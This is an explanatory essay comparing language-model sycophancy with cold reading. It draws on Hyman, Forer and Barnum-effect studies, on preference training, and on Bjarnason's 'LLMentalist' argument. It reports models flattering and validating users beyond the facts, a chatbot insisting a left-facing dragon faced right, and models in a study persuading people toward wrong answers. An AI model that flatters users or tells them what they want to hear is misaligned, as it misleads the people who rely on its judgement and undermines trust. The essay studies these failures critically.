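# Sycophantic Language Models and Cold Reading

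## Cold reading, preference training and the claim that connects them

Cold reading is the practice of persuading a stranger that one knows their character and problems, without prior knowledge of them. Palm readers, astrologers and mediums practise it, some without realising it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to agree with their users and praise them more than the facts warrant, which resembles one part of cold reading. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, and many trace it to a stage of training in which people's preferences between answers shape what the model produces. Baldur Bjarnason (2023), a web developer in Iceland, argued that this kind of training had accidentally turned chatbots into cold readers.

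### What a cold reader does

The classic account of cold reading is by Ray Hyman, a psychologist at the University of Oregon. His *Cold Reading* (1977) describes methods ranging from a fixed reading to an interactive one. The fixed reading, or stock spiel, is a prepared text that the reader gives to every client or picks from a small memorised set, with one version for the young and unmarried and another for the old. It consists of Barnum statements, which are true of most people but sound personal, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." People tend to accept such statements as accurate descriptions of themselves in particular. This tendency is called the Barnum effect, or the Forer effect after Bertram Forer, the psychologist who demonstrated it on his own students.

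In an interactive reading, the reader sizes up the client's clothing, speech and posture and guesses what is troubling him. He then mentions a broad category of problem and watches for a reaction. He pursues that category if the reaction is good and tries another if it is bad. The client usually starts talking before long, and the reader later repeats what he has heard as if he had divined it.

Hyman retells a case from the 1930s in which a woman of about thirty visited a character reader. She wore expensive jewellery, a wedding band, a cheap black dress and shoes of a kind then advertised for people with foot trouble. The reader took the dress and the band to mean that her husband had recently died. He inferred from the jewellery that the marriage had been comfortable, from the cheap dress that the money had gone, and from the shoes that she now worked on her feet. Since most of his female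 clients came about love or money, he concluded that a man had proposed and that she felt guilty about remarrying so soon. He told her to go ahead, which was what she had come to hear. The story is a magician's anecdote and may have been embellished, but it shows how much a reader can infer from observation and a knowledge of what usually troubles people.

Psi Encyclopedia's *Cold Reading*, an entry by Chris Roe in a reference work on psychical research, arranges the techniques in a hierarchy. The reader first sets the stage by presenting himself as competent, asking for the client's cooperation and preparing an excuse for failures. Next comes the stock spiel, which needs no contact with the client. The reader then classifies the client by age, sex and appearance, and ranks the problems such people tend to have. Non-verbal feedback, such as a nod or a frown, lets him choose between possibilities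 he already has in mind, and Roe reserves the name "true" cold reading for this. With verbal feedback, the client supplies facts, either freely or through fishing, in which the reader draws them out and later presents them as his own insight. At the top is hot reading, which uses information the reader gathered before the session, such as from a coat left in the waiting room or, more recently, from Facebook. The higher techniques rely on the lower ones, and readers switch between them as opportunities arise.

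Roe built this model from the published literature, including manuals that fake psychics write for one another, and from work with one professional. It describes the techniques but does not measure how well each one works. Roe also warns that writers use the term so loosely that it may stop explaining anything. Some apply it even to hot reading, which relies on information gathered beforehand. The warning also applies to language models. A chatbot that gives in to a user's mistake about the capital of Australia has not inferred anything about the user's character, and calling that cold reading would make the term meaningless.

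All these techniques depend on personal validation, which means judging a reading, a test or an adviser by whether it feels right to the client. Hyman relates this to the difference between being persuaded by an experience and being convinced, as people ought to be, by logical and scientific procedures. Personal validation only persuades, and it persuades the cold reader as well as the client. Satisfied clients make the reader more confident in his method, whether or not it works, and his confidence makes the next reading more persuasive. This happened to Hyman, who came to believe in palmistry while he practised it. Someone can therefore become good at cold reading without intending to deceive anyone, or even knowing that they are doing it, by keeping whatever pleases clients and dropping the rest.

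### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy, in a language model, is the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts support. Published definitions differ mainly in breadth. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which develops a questionnaire for the trait, a popular definition from Sharma and colleagues covers answers that fit the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, include any excessive or uncritical validation of what the user asserts, whether fact, judgment or feeling. Their definition is closer to cold reading, because much of a cold reader's material is the client's feelings about himself.

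A wide definition of sycophancy could include ordinary courtesy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) therefore requires three conditions: the user gives a cue, the answer shifts towards it, and the answer becomes worse by some accepted standard. If a user correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, a model that agrees is not being sycophantic, because agreeing doesn't make its answer worse. A model is probably being sycophantic if it calls a dull chapter superb after the novelist mentions how much the chapter means to her.

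By that test, sycophancy and cold reading overlap but are not the same. A fortune teller can recite a stock spiel without any cue from the client. A model that gave every user the same warm, general description of their character would be doing the same thing, but its answers would not have shifted towards any user. Sycophancy can also occur without cold reading, as in the example of the capital of Australia.

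In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five main ways researchers measure sycophancy and pointed out that current research does not evaluate how people perceive the answers. Cold reading depends on that perception, because vague statements work only if the client feels known. Counts of sycophantic answers, however careful, therefore cannot by themselves show whether a model does what a cold reader does.

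*Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues that "complacent" describes language models better than "sycophantic", because a sycophant flatters to gain something and models have no interests to advance. Du and colleagues keep the word "sycophancy" but also see no intention behind it, and attribute it to training data, optimisation objectives and design choices. The lack of intention does little to weaken the comparison with cold reading, because Hyman's account already includes readers who do not mean to deceive anyone. A more practical difference is that chatbots work mostly through text. In a typical chat the model cannot see a user's frown or judge what their clothes cost, so one level of Roe's hierarchy does not apply and the model has to classify the user by what they type.

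### How preference training works

Preference training starts from a model that can already write fluently. The developer has it produce two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person, or another model that imitates people's judgments, marks which is better. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, on a large number of these comparisons. Given a prompt and an answer, the reward model returns a score, which is higher for the kinds of answer the judges preferred. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

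None of these steps requires an answer to be true. When judges go by impression, the reward model learns to favor answers that make a good impression, though judges who check the facts teach it to favor true answers to some extent. Judging by impression is close to personal validation, but a paid rater usually judges a reply to somebody else's question, and so is more like a bystander at a reading than the client. The fit is better when developers use ratings that users give to replies in their own conversations. It is worst when developers train on tasks with an automatic check, such as code that has to pass its tests, because nobody's impression affects the score.

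### Bjarnason's argument

The comparison between computer programs and psychics is older than modern chatbots. Hyman called "Doctor", a version of Joseph Weizenbaum's conversation program ELIZA, a primitive cold reader. Bjarnason added a cause. His short note of 26 May 2023 suggested that the fine-tuning behind ChatGPT in effect optimises for the Barnum effect: "Answers that feel more accurate get rated as more accurate and promoted." The full essay, *The LLMentalist Effect*, followed on 4 July and compares a psychic's show with a chatbot session in six stages.

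| Stage | At the psychic's show | In the chatbot session |
|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | People open to psychics attend, and sceptics mostly stay away | Enthusiasts use chatbots most, and sceptics try them less |
| Setting the scene | Publicity and dimmed lights raise hopes; talk of faint, unclear messages excuses errors | Hype raises hopes; talk of "early days" and "hallucinations" excuses errors |
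| Narrowing down | A statement aimed at a block of seats finds someone who reacts | The user's prompt supplies the context; many users take the answer and leave, and some stay to converse |
| Testing | Questions that sound specific but fit many people convince the client that a reading is under way | Replies that sound specific convince the user that the chatbot has understood |
| Validation loop | Confident guesses, built on earlier answers, keep landing | Each new question brings another plausible reply, and the user's conviction grows |
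| Conviction | The client leaves sure of the psychic's powers | The user leaves sure that the chatbot reasons |

Cold reading relies mostly on the validation loop. Bjarnason calls the devices that keep the loop going "validation statements". Barnum statements are the best known. Others are the vanishing negative, a question such as "you don't play the piano?" that the psychic can claim as a hit whatever the answer; the rainbow ruse, which credits the client with both a trait and its opposite; and shotgunning, a rapid series of guesses from which the client remembers the one that hit.

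Bjarnason then explains how a chatbot could have acquired such habits. Raters rank whole answers, so their feedback cannot easily correct a particular fact. They are badly paid, seldom know the subject and have little time to check anything, so they judge by tone and structure. The reward model is probably just another language model and has no access to the facts either, so it can only learn how answers sound when people have rated them as accurate. On this account, the developers unintentionally built a mentalist without knowing how mentalists work, and were among the first people it fooled, much as some psychics fool themselves.

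The argument about raters is plausible but incomplete. Raters who go by tone will reward answers that sound accurate. A vague remark that would suit anybody can sound accurate, but so can a detailed answer, which would win in many comparisons. The essay reports no experiment, and its examples of validation statements come from psychics. Only measurement could show whether preference training favours Barnum statements over concrete detail.

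### Three claims, one of which fails

The essay conflates three claims that can be true or false independently. The resemblance claim is that chatbot answers are like a psychic's validation statements. The selection claim is that preference training favours such answers. The illusion claim, which goes much further, is that the apparent intelligence of chatbots is itself an illusion like the psychic's, produced in the user's mind by statistically generic text.

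The illusion claim drew the most attention. The year after the essay appeared, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus presented its paired stages in *LLMs aren’t very bright. Why are so many people fooled?* and called them "Both damning and correct." He added that people who believe in language models "have played themselves."

The fullest objection came in December 2025. Freethought Blogs' *A psychic’s con* rejects the choice Bjarnason offers between a new kind of mind, invented by accident, and an illusion in the user. It suggests that engineers might simply have set out to imitate parts of human thinking and partly succeeded. The blogger describes asking ChatGPT why a short Japanese blade looked smeared after each polishing session. ChatGPT answered that the stones suited to the modern alloy the blogger had trained on were wrong for this traditional steel, and listed the next grits to try.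 A human expert agreed the next day about the difference in the steel, and the temper line later stood out as it should. ChatGPT also gave working commands for cutting a 3D model into three pieces. A stock-spiel reading can't do this, because it relies on the client to stretch a vague remark until it fits, and a wrong command fails however the user interprets it.

One satisfied user is still weak evidence, particularly in a dispute about whether satisfied users fool themselves. Mathematics offers something firmer. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 that governs the distribution of the prime numbers. He had worked it out with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof took the form of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day the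 Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it on four grounds:

- Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which already stood in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code is the one in Mathlib.
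- Several proof checkers accepted the export, and two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

These checks don't depend on how anybody feels about Claude. In Hyman's terms, they are a matter of conviction rather than persuasion. Hardly anyone finds the proof persuasive to read. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the text version at 60,000 pages and describes it as basically incomprehensible. A psychic reading, by contrast, delights the client but would not survive a check.

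Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, also called the result "truly, genuinely amazing", while stressing that Alpöge had guided the work over months and that artificial general intelligence had not arrived. Alpöge contributed a good deal, but Claude produced most of the steps he left out, so his guidance does not support the illusion claim. A talkative client can supply the insight in a cold reading by filling gaps with his own meaning, but a proof checker rejects a proof that has gaps. Anthropic also reported that a team of AI agents had written a complete Lean version of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a little under two weeks. The agents followed Wiles's proof closely, and the ideas were all human and already in print. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 30 hours for the same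 job with a newer model, and lists software migrations that the company's engineers could not otherwise have completed.

So the illusion claim is false. The comparison with psychics does not depend on whether such systems are conscious or think as people do. The reply also does not show that every chatbot answer is reliable. A commenter under the blogger's post had asked for a picture of a dragon flying to the right and got one flying to the left. When asked about it, the chatbot said the dragon faced right. It changed its answer only when the commenter asked which edge of the picture a line from the dragon's eye through its snout would meet. Like the successes, this failure came to light through a check that did not depend on anyone's impression.

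The resemblance claim and the selection claim are unaffected, because neither assumes that the machine is stupid. Hyman describes the accomplished cold reader as highly skilled, with a good memory, sharp observation and a store of facts about how different sorts of people live. A model that can prove theorems is, if anything, better equipped for that work than ELIZA was. The selection claim has some support. *PARROT* (2025), a paper on testing models for sycophancy, summarises the finding of Sharma and colleagues that models fitted to human comparisons give extra weight to answers that match users' beliefs. That finding concerns beliefs in general and is not yet evidence about statements that make people feel known.

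The two claims matter most for questions that have no outside check, and people ask chatbots many of these, such as what they are like, whether a quarrel was their fault, or whether their novel is any good. The blogger who relied on the steel to settle the argument about polishing also asked the chatbot to describe the blogger's own character, and called the result "brutal. And true." The description may well have been true, since the chatbot seems to have had earlier conversations to draw on and the blogger expected regular readers to agree. But a stock spiel also makes clients feel seen through, and we can't tell from the post whether the next user would have found the same description equally brutal and true.

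## General statements that people accept as personal

Psychologists have studied the Barnum effect since the 1940s, mostly with variations on one classroom trick. Its inventor, Bertram Forer, used it to criticize his own profession. He thought that clinicians who relied on personal validation were making the same mistake as a fortune teller's customers.

### Forer's experiment

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Forer recalls meeting a nightclub graphologist who wanted to read his handwriting. The graphologist argued that his method was scientific because his clients confirmed his readings. Forer answered that a psychologist could get the same confirmation blindfolded.

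Forer demonstrated this in his introductory psychology class. The students had heard about his Diagnostic Interest Blank, a questionnaire that covers hobbies, reading, job duties and secret hopes, and they asked to take it. Thirty-nine of them filled it in. A week later he gave each one a typed personality sketch with the student's name on it. All 39 sketches were identical, so he seated the students two places apart to keep them from noticing. The seating didn't arouse suspicion because they had a quiz that day. The sketch consisted of 13 statements, most of which he had taken from an astrology book sold at newsstands.

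The students read their sketches, turned the paper over, and rated the questionnaire from zero to five on how well it revealed personality. They then rated how well the sketch captured their basic characteristics. Finally, they marked each statement in the sketch as true, false or impossible to judge.

The questionnaire received 13 fives, 25 fours and one three. The sketch received 16 fives, 18 fours, four threes and a two, an average of 4.26. When Forer asked for a show of hands, nearly everyone agreed that the test had done a good job. He then read out the first statement and asked who had something similar. Every hand went up, and the class burst out laughing.

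The verdicts on the separate statements varied more. The table shortens the statements and puts them in order of acceptance.

| Statement | True | False | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tends to be self-critical | 38 | 0 | 1 |
| Sometimes doubts having made the right decision | 38 | 0 | 1 |
| Likes some variety and dislikes restrictions | 37 | 1 | 1 |
| Controlled on the outside, insecure inside | 35 | 3 | 1 |
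| Has learned not to be too frank with others | 35 | 2 | 2 |
| Outgoing at some times, reserved at others | 34 | 1 | 4 |
| Proud of thinking independently | 34 | 3 | 2 |
| Has weaknesses but can usually make up for them | 31 | 0 | 8 |
| Needs to be liked and admired | 28 | 4 | 7 |
| Security is a major goal | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| Has a lot of unused capacity | 23 | 1 | 15 |
| Has had problems of sexual adjustment | 18 | 9 | 12 |
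| Some aspirations are unrealistic | 12 | 9 | 18 |

The average student accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements. (The counts in the paper's table give an average of 10.0, a small inconsistency in the original.) The statement about being sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved is a rainbow ruse and can hardly fail. But the students did not agree with everything they read. Only 12 admitted to unrealistic aspirations, and fewer than half accepted the remark about sexual adjustment.

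Forer found that students who accepted more statements gave the sketch higher marks, but their marks for the questionnaire showed no such relation. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a two, but still gave the questionnaire a four. Forer concluded that people accept the whole sketch once they agree with a certain minimum of it, and then extend this acceptance uncritically to the questionnaire. The lack of a statistical relation is weak evidence for this, because 38 of the 39 marks for the questionnaire were fours or fives and so hardly varied. But the marks do show that students approved of the questionnaire without needing a close fit.

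Three weeks later, Forer told the students that he had erased the names from their rating sheets and asked them to write down their ratings again from memory. Of the 16 who had given the sketch a five, only eight wrote down a five again. He thought the others had misremembered to protect their self-esteem, though some may have remembered but not wanted to admit to a five once they knew about the trick.

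The experiment had no comparison group. Nobody rated a genuine sketch or rated the same 13 statements as a description of people in general. Later experiments added both comparisons.

### Genuine sketches, personal labels and random answers

In 1955, Norman Sundberg compared genuine personality sketches with fake ones. According to Hyman, 44 students took the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long and carefully standardised personality test, and two psychologists experienced with the test used the results to write a sketch of each student. Each student then received their own sketch and a fake one and chose the better description, and 26 of them chose the fake.

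Sundberg's result suggests that the students could not recognise the description based on their own answers, which is a problem for anyone who relies on personal validation. It does not support Hyman's inference that universal statements have more appeal than the best a trained psychologist can offer. If all 44 students had chosen by tossing a coin, at least 26 would have picked the fake description in about one trial out of seven.

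Students in later experiments did somewhat better at a presumably easier task, which was to reject the opposite of their own profile rather than a text that fits everybody. Dickson and Kelly's 1985 review, *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, describes experiments in which Greene and colleagues offered students their real test profile and its exact opposite. Final-year and graduate students reliably picked the real one. Second-year students did so only in the second of two experiments, and not by much.

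C. R. Snyder, at the University of Kansas, studied what happens when people believe that a sketch is about them. On a scale from 1 to 5, his subjects usually rated a Barnum sketch between 3 and 4 if he described it as true of people in general, and about 4.5 if he said it was written for them personally. Dickson and Kelly list several replications and two studies that found no significant difference.

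In a related experiment, Snyder presented the sketch as astrology. He told one group that it was generally true of people. A second group had given the year and month of their birth, and a third had also given the day. Hyman reports average ratings of 3.2, 3.76 and 4.98. The last figure is probably a mistake, since it would mean that nearly everyone gave the maximum rating of 5. Kaye, in a 2007 magazine article about horoscopes, *Valuing the Irrational*, reports 3.24, 3.76 and 4.38 for what is evidently the same experiment. Startup (1984), in a thesis on astrology, describes Snyder's averages as rising in an almost straight line, which also fits 4.38 better. By Kaye's figures, acceptance was a little over one point higher among people who had given a full date of birth than among those told the sketch was generally true, although all the groups received the same sketch.

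The sociologist Harold Garfinkel removed the description altogether. His subjects believed a psychiatry department was looking for new ways to advise people about personal problems. Each described the background to a serious problem and then asked a counsellor in the next room yes-or-no questions. The counsellor answered them using a table of random numbers. According to Hyman, the typical subject was sure the counsellor had understood the problem and was giving sound advice.

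Hyman gives no count and no comparison with a counsellor who was really listening. Even so, the case shows that base rates cannot be the whole explanation, because a random "yes" describes no one and so cannot be true of most people. The subjects supplied the insight themselves, through the questions they chose and the reasons they found for each answer. Hyman regards this as ordinary comprehension. Listeners always use background knowledge and expectation to fill gaps in what they hear, even when there is no message.

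### What the mistake is

Forer accused most of his students of a logical error. Dickson and Kelly think that much of the later literature was unfair to its subjects. They argue that people accept Barnum statements because the statements fit and there is nothing else to compare them with. Hardly anyone would accept a statement that they have one brown eye and one grey, because it fits almost no one.

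This objection is right about the statements but doesn't address the judgement of the test. A self-critical student is right to tick "true" beside a remark about self-criticism, but wrong to treat the match as good evidence that the test measures her personality. Suppose she initially thinks the test is equally likely to be perfect or to print the same text for everybody. A perfect test would certainly be right about her, while the identical text would be right about 38 students in 39, going by Forer's table. The match should therefore raise her confidence that the test is perfect from 50% to just under 51%. If the statement had been true of only one student in 20, the match should have raised her confidence to about 95%.

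In the 1950s, Hyman ran an experiment with his students that separated their judgement of individual statements from their judgement of a whole personality sketch. Everyone received a Barnum sketch. Half thought it came from an astrologer, and the other half thought it came from a new test called the Harvard Basic Personality Profile. Both groups found the individual statements about equally true, but the group that believed in the test rated the whole sketch significantly higher. When Hyman talked to the students afterwards, he found that the astrology group, who distrusted the source, had noticed that the statements would fit anyone, while the other group thought they had received an accurate and unique portrait.

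In 1977, Roger Greene asked students whether a Barnum sketch was accurate and, separately, whether it described them as unique individuals. They answered yes to the first and no to the second, and recognised that the sketch would suit their classmates just as well. Harris and Greene later found that students rated Barnum feedback as more accurate but less individual than their real test results.

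Other experimenters found that people rated "their" sketch as truer of themselves than of people in general, apparently contradicting the findings above. Dickson and Kelly suggest that the two kinds of question measure different things, and that people may separate accuracy from uniqueness only when an experimenter prompts them. The findings are also compatible if people rate a sketch as very accurate for everyone and slightly more accurate for themselves. Startup, who reviewed several of the same studies, warns that the effects were small and that the subjects were university students.

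In the early 1980s Geoffrey Dean gave astrological readings to 22 people who were already interested in astrology. The readings listed specific traits, each printed beside its opposite, so vagueness could not explain why people accepted them. For half the subjects, Dean had altered the birth chart to imply the reverse of the real one. He also warned everyone twice about the ways people misjudge such readings. Startup reports that the subjects with real charts accepted 96% of the traits assigned to them, and those with reversed charts accepted 97%. If they had been comparing the traits with what they knew of themselves, at least one group should have rejected many of them. The subjects were believers, and each group had only 11 people, but the result means that even specific statements can take people in if they trust the source.

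A description can change how people see themselves. Dickson and Kelly cite an experiment in which people read astrological profiles that described them as either high or low in dominance. The people described as high in dominance then rated themselves as more dominant on a personality questionnaire. When users are asked whether a description fits them, their answers may therefore reflect how the description has just changed their view of themselves.

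### Statements that sound specific

Professional readers also use stock statements that are less vague than Forer's, and Roe distinguishes two kinds. Specific generalisations sound particular but fit many people. For example, a reader might tell a woman that she used to wear her hair much longer or shorter, which is probably true. Specific trivia are details such as a box of unsorted photographs or a garment bought new and never worn. People forget these details unless they turn out to be right, so they suit shotgunning.

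The usual explanation for why clients accept general statements as personal is that they underestimate how many other people the statements fit. The evidence for this is mixed. The psychologist Susan Blackmore asked newspaper readers whether statements of this kind were true of them, such as having a scar on the left knee, a cat, or a recording of Handel's *Water Music*. Nearly a third of the sample agreed with them, which shows how often a blind guess can succeed. But the readers thought the statements were more likely to be true of other people than of themselves, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

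Roe also doubts a second popular explanation, that clients remember the hits and forget the misses. He finds little evidence that people who visit psychics recall statements they rated as accurate better than those they rated as inaccurate. This may still happen, but it hasn't been established.

Clients sometimes improve a statement by reinterpreting it. Roe retells an example from the magician James Randi, who was a guest on a Canadian television programme when a psychic told the host that she saw January, and that "there would have to be something strong" connected with it. The host was sceptical of the reading overall, but he later credited her with finding out that his birthday was in January, although she had not mentioned a birthday.

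Specific generalisations matter for chatbots because a detailed description can still fit many people. A model could fill a character sketch with concrete-sounding details, and the sketch could still suit half its users. To check, one would have to count how many people each detail is true of.

### Computers and experts as the source

Snyder, Larsen and Bloom (1976), in *Acceptance of general personality interpretations*, found no difference in how readily people accepted personality sketches credited to psychological tests, handwriting analysis and astrology. The Center for Inquiry (1991) adds palmistry, interviews and Tarot cards to the supposed methods that lead people to accept such sketches. Dickson and Kelly, however, see a weak tendency to prefer sketches from projective tests, in which a psychologist interprets what people see in inkblots or ambiguous pictures.

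Several experiments tested whether people accept a profile more readily when they think a computer produced it. Snyder and Larson compared computer printouts with handwritten profiles in 1972 and found no significant difference, only a slight tendency in the computer's favour. Orpen and Jamotte told students that a computer, a psychologist or a fellow student had analysed their answers. The computer and the psychologist both averaged 3.48. Dickson and Kelly print 2.37 for the fellow student, which is probably a misprint, because they also report that the three groups did not differ significantly. Baillargeon and Danis expected the computer's prestige to make people accept unflattering profiles more readily, but it did not.

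The reader's status made little difference either. In one study, students gave a Barnum sketch to friends after admitting that they had little experience of testing. The friends' ratings averaged 4.05, compared with 4.38 in an earlier experiment in which a psychologist delivered the sketch. In another study, ratings averaged 4.6 for both a graduate student and a clinical psychologist. According to the review, status does matter for unfavourable readings, which people accept more readily from someone of high standing.

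Many of these groups had only 20 to 30 members, so the experiments could have missed a modest effect. They also tested a computer that only scored a form and could not discuss the result with anyone.

### Predictions credited to AI

Eunhae Lee updated the classroom trick in a master's thesis at MIT, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024). Of the 300 people who signed up online, 238 remained after Lee excluded those who gave incomplete answers or failed attention checks. Participants gave the date, hour and place of their birth, took a short personality test and played an investment game in which they divided 10,000 virtual dollars among high-, medium- and low-risk investments over ten rounds.

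Lee told participants they would receive personal predictions about their future investing from astrology, personality analysis and an AI model, but all three predictions had been prepared in advance. Half the participants read that they made rational decisions, controlled their emotions well and would do better than average. The other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse. Each participant's three predictions had the same content apart from an opening line about the Moon and Saturn, a Myers-Briggs profile or digital traces.

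Each participant rated each prediction from 1 to 7 on how valid, personal, reliable and useful it seemed. In the statistical model, a baseline participant (a woman with a bachelor's degree and average scores on the other measures) rated the favourable AI prediction 5.10 for validity. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower, and personality analysis did not differ significantly from AI. Participants rated the AI prediction 0.23 points higher for being personal than for being valid, although it contained nothing personal. They trusted its source less than its message, rating its reliability 0.91 points below its validity.

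In Lee's study, people found fictitious AI predictions convincing when the predictions were favourable. They rated unfavourable ones 1.19 points lower for validity, just below the middle of the scale. Much of the apparent trust in AI may therefore be pleasure at good news, although Lee concludes that people generally find such predictions convincing.

Participants who believed the astrological and personality predictions also tended to believe the AI prediction, as did those with stronger paranormal beliefs. An analytical thinking style made no significant difference to how valid participants found the AI prediction. Lee interprets this as a "rational superstition" about AI. The correlation between ratings of the three sources is weaker evidence for that than it appears, because participants were rating nearly the same text three times. Someone who is level-headed about money would have good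 reason to agree with it every time. It was also sensible to rate AI above astrology, because the participants had just made ten rounds of decisions on a computer, and an AI model could have learned something from those decisions that astrology could not provide.

The experiment lacks Snyder's control condition, in which people rate the same text as a description of investors in general, so it cannot show how much of the score came from believing that the prediction was personal. It also tests only the effect of the label "AI", not of what chatbots write, because no model wrote replies to the participants.

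### Assistants that are always wrong

Forer's students could compare the sketch with their own lives, but people often ask a chatbot about things they cannot check. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied whether people notice a bad adviser when they cannot check its advice.

Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four conversations, the model was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, depending on the participant. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The study measured how often participants switched to the model's answer in that last conversation.

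| Experiment | Told the correct answer after each conversation | Model always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

In the first two experiments, the last question was one the participant felt unsure about, which made persuasion easy. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance in the first. The third experiment was a harder test because the last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model argued for the wrong answer. Even so, a model that had misled participants four times persuaded 48% of those who had received no feedback to give up their correct answer. The gap between 48% and 38% is not statistically significant, so the bad record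 made no clear difference.

People could tell true answers from false ones to some extent. In the first conversation of the second experiment, on questions they felt sure about, the model's true answers persuaded them 88% of the time and its false answers 54%. Afterwards, they judged that the always-wrong model had made more errors than the always-right one, but they did not act on that impression when the next question came.

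The models, GPT-4.5 in the first two experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, were instructed to persuade, which ordinary chatbots are not, and the questions were not about anyone's character. The experiments bear on cold reading because they show that people who got feedback learned, at least partly, to discount a bad adviser. A Barnum statement also gives the user feedback, but it almost always favours the adviser. Someone who tries out a chatbot by asking for a character sketch, and recognises herself in it, has in effect watched it get several questions right. Jones and colleagues found that trust in the models started high and mostly fell when people saw errors. If the same is true of character sketches, a run of easy hits would give the user no reason to lower her trust before she asks about something that matters. No experiment has tested how Barnum statements from a chatbot affect trust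 in its later advice.

### When a description is specific and right

Very little research has measured whether ordinary chatbots describe their users in general or specific terms. Lee wrote the predictions in advance, and Jones and colleagues used questions about the physical world and logic, so neither study measured this. Chatbots' descriptions may be more specific than Forer's 13 statements, because a chatbot often has far more information about the person than Forer used. He ignored what his students had written, while a language model computes its answer from the user's message. If the message is long, the answer can be both specific and correct.

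*Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) tested a related ability. GPT-4 chatted with people, and in one condition it was instructed to get to know them and assess five broad personality traits without commenting on their personality during the chat. The researchers then fed each transcript back to the model three times, averaged the scores and compared them with the users' own answers to an established personality questionnaire. This is a much better check than personal validation, because users who have not heard the model's opinion cannot be flattered by it, and their questionnaire answers cannot shift towards it in the way that answers about dominance shifted towards the astrological profile.

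A model that can infer a user's traits may still write a vague description when the user asks for one. Scores on five scales distinguish between people because the model has to commit to numbers, whereas prose lets it stay general. Suppose a woman sends a chatbot two pages about a quarrel with her sister over their mother's care. The chatbot could reply that she gives a great deal to others and sometimes forgets her own needs, which would suit most people who write two pages about a family quarrel. It could instead point out that she mentions the cost of the care home six times and what her mother wants only once, and suggest that the quarrel may be about money. That reply might annoy her, and its interpretation might be wrong, but she can check the counts against her message.

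## Flattery and validation

A Barnum statement works because it fits, but clients enjoy some fitting statements more than others. Hyman ends his thirteen rules for character readers by telling them to flatter clients at every opportunity (Rule 12) and to tell clients what they want to hear (Rule 13, his "golden rule"). In a mock self-help paper he wrote for his students in 1955, he advised more bluntly that the way to become popular is to talk to people about themselves but never tell them the truth.

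Hyman thinks that even clients who protest at flattery cherish it. He advises telling them that they distrust flatterers and can't believe anyone would praise them without an ulterior motive. This apparent concession is another compliment, because it implies that the client is hard to fool. It is probably also a Barnum statement, since few people would say that they trust flatterers.

Clients may want to hear something other than praise. According to Hyman, many have already made up their minds and only want support for their decision, like the widow who hoped to hear that she could remarry. Others want a promise. Hyman retells the case of a patient of Sigmund Freud's who praised a fortune teller even though he had predicted that she would have twins and she never had any children. In Hyman's version, Freud concluded that the fortune teller had sensed how badly she wanted children.

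Hyman simplifies the story. The fortune teller, who saw clients in a Paris hotel, told the woman that she would marry and have two children by 32. She was 27, looked younger, and had taken off her wedding ring before going in. Freud noticed that her mother had had two children by 32 and was inclined to suspect telepathy. But a fortune teller doesn't need telepathy to promise marriage and children to a young woman without a ring. He was wrong on both counts, since she was already married and did not have two children by 32. At 43 she still remembered the prediction with pleasure. A failed prediction is an outside check that should discredit a reader, but this one did not change her opinion of him.

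### Experiments on favourable wording

Sundberg's fake sketch for male students, which Hyman reprints, describes a likeable, optimistic man with no nervous symptoms and contains nothing unfavourable. Dickson and Kelly report that two judges counted five favourable statements for every unfavourable one in the sketches Sundberg's students accepted most readily, and two for every unfavourable one in the least accepted. This is indirect evidence, because the judges did the counting afterwards and the sketches may have differed in other ways.

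Later experimenters wrote favourable and unfavourable sketches in advance. Dickson and Kelly list five such studies, and in all of them people accepted the favourable sketches more readily. The only exception in their review is a 1973 study by Dmitruk, Collins and Clinger, in which students seemed to accept both kinds equally. But in that study judges rated the students' comments, and the students never rated the sketches themselves, so the measure may have been too crude. In two later studies, students rated the sketches themselves and the usual preference returned. Collins and Dmitruk were among the researchers who found it. Results from Lee's fictitious AI predictions about investing fit the same pattern.

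It is less clear that people accept favourable statements because they are flattering. Rewording a statement to make it unfavourable also changes its base rate. "Your friends like you" is true of more students than "Your friends dislike you", so a student who accepts the first and rejects the second may be right. Mosher's 1965 experiment suggests that vanity also contributes. People who scored high on a questionnaire about the need for approval accepted favourable sketches more readily than other people, and unfavourable ones less readily. The correlations were modest, at about 0.3, and people who need approval may already have a more favourable view of themselves.

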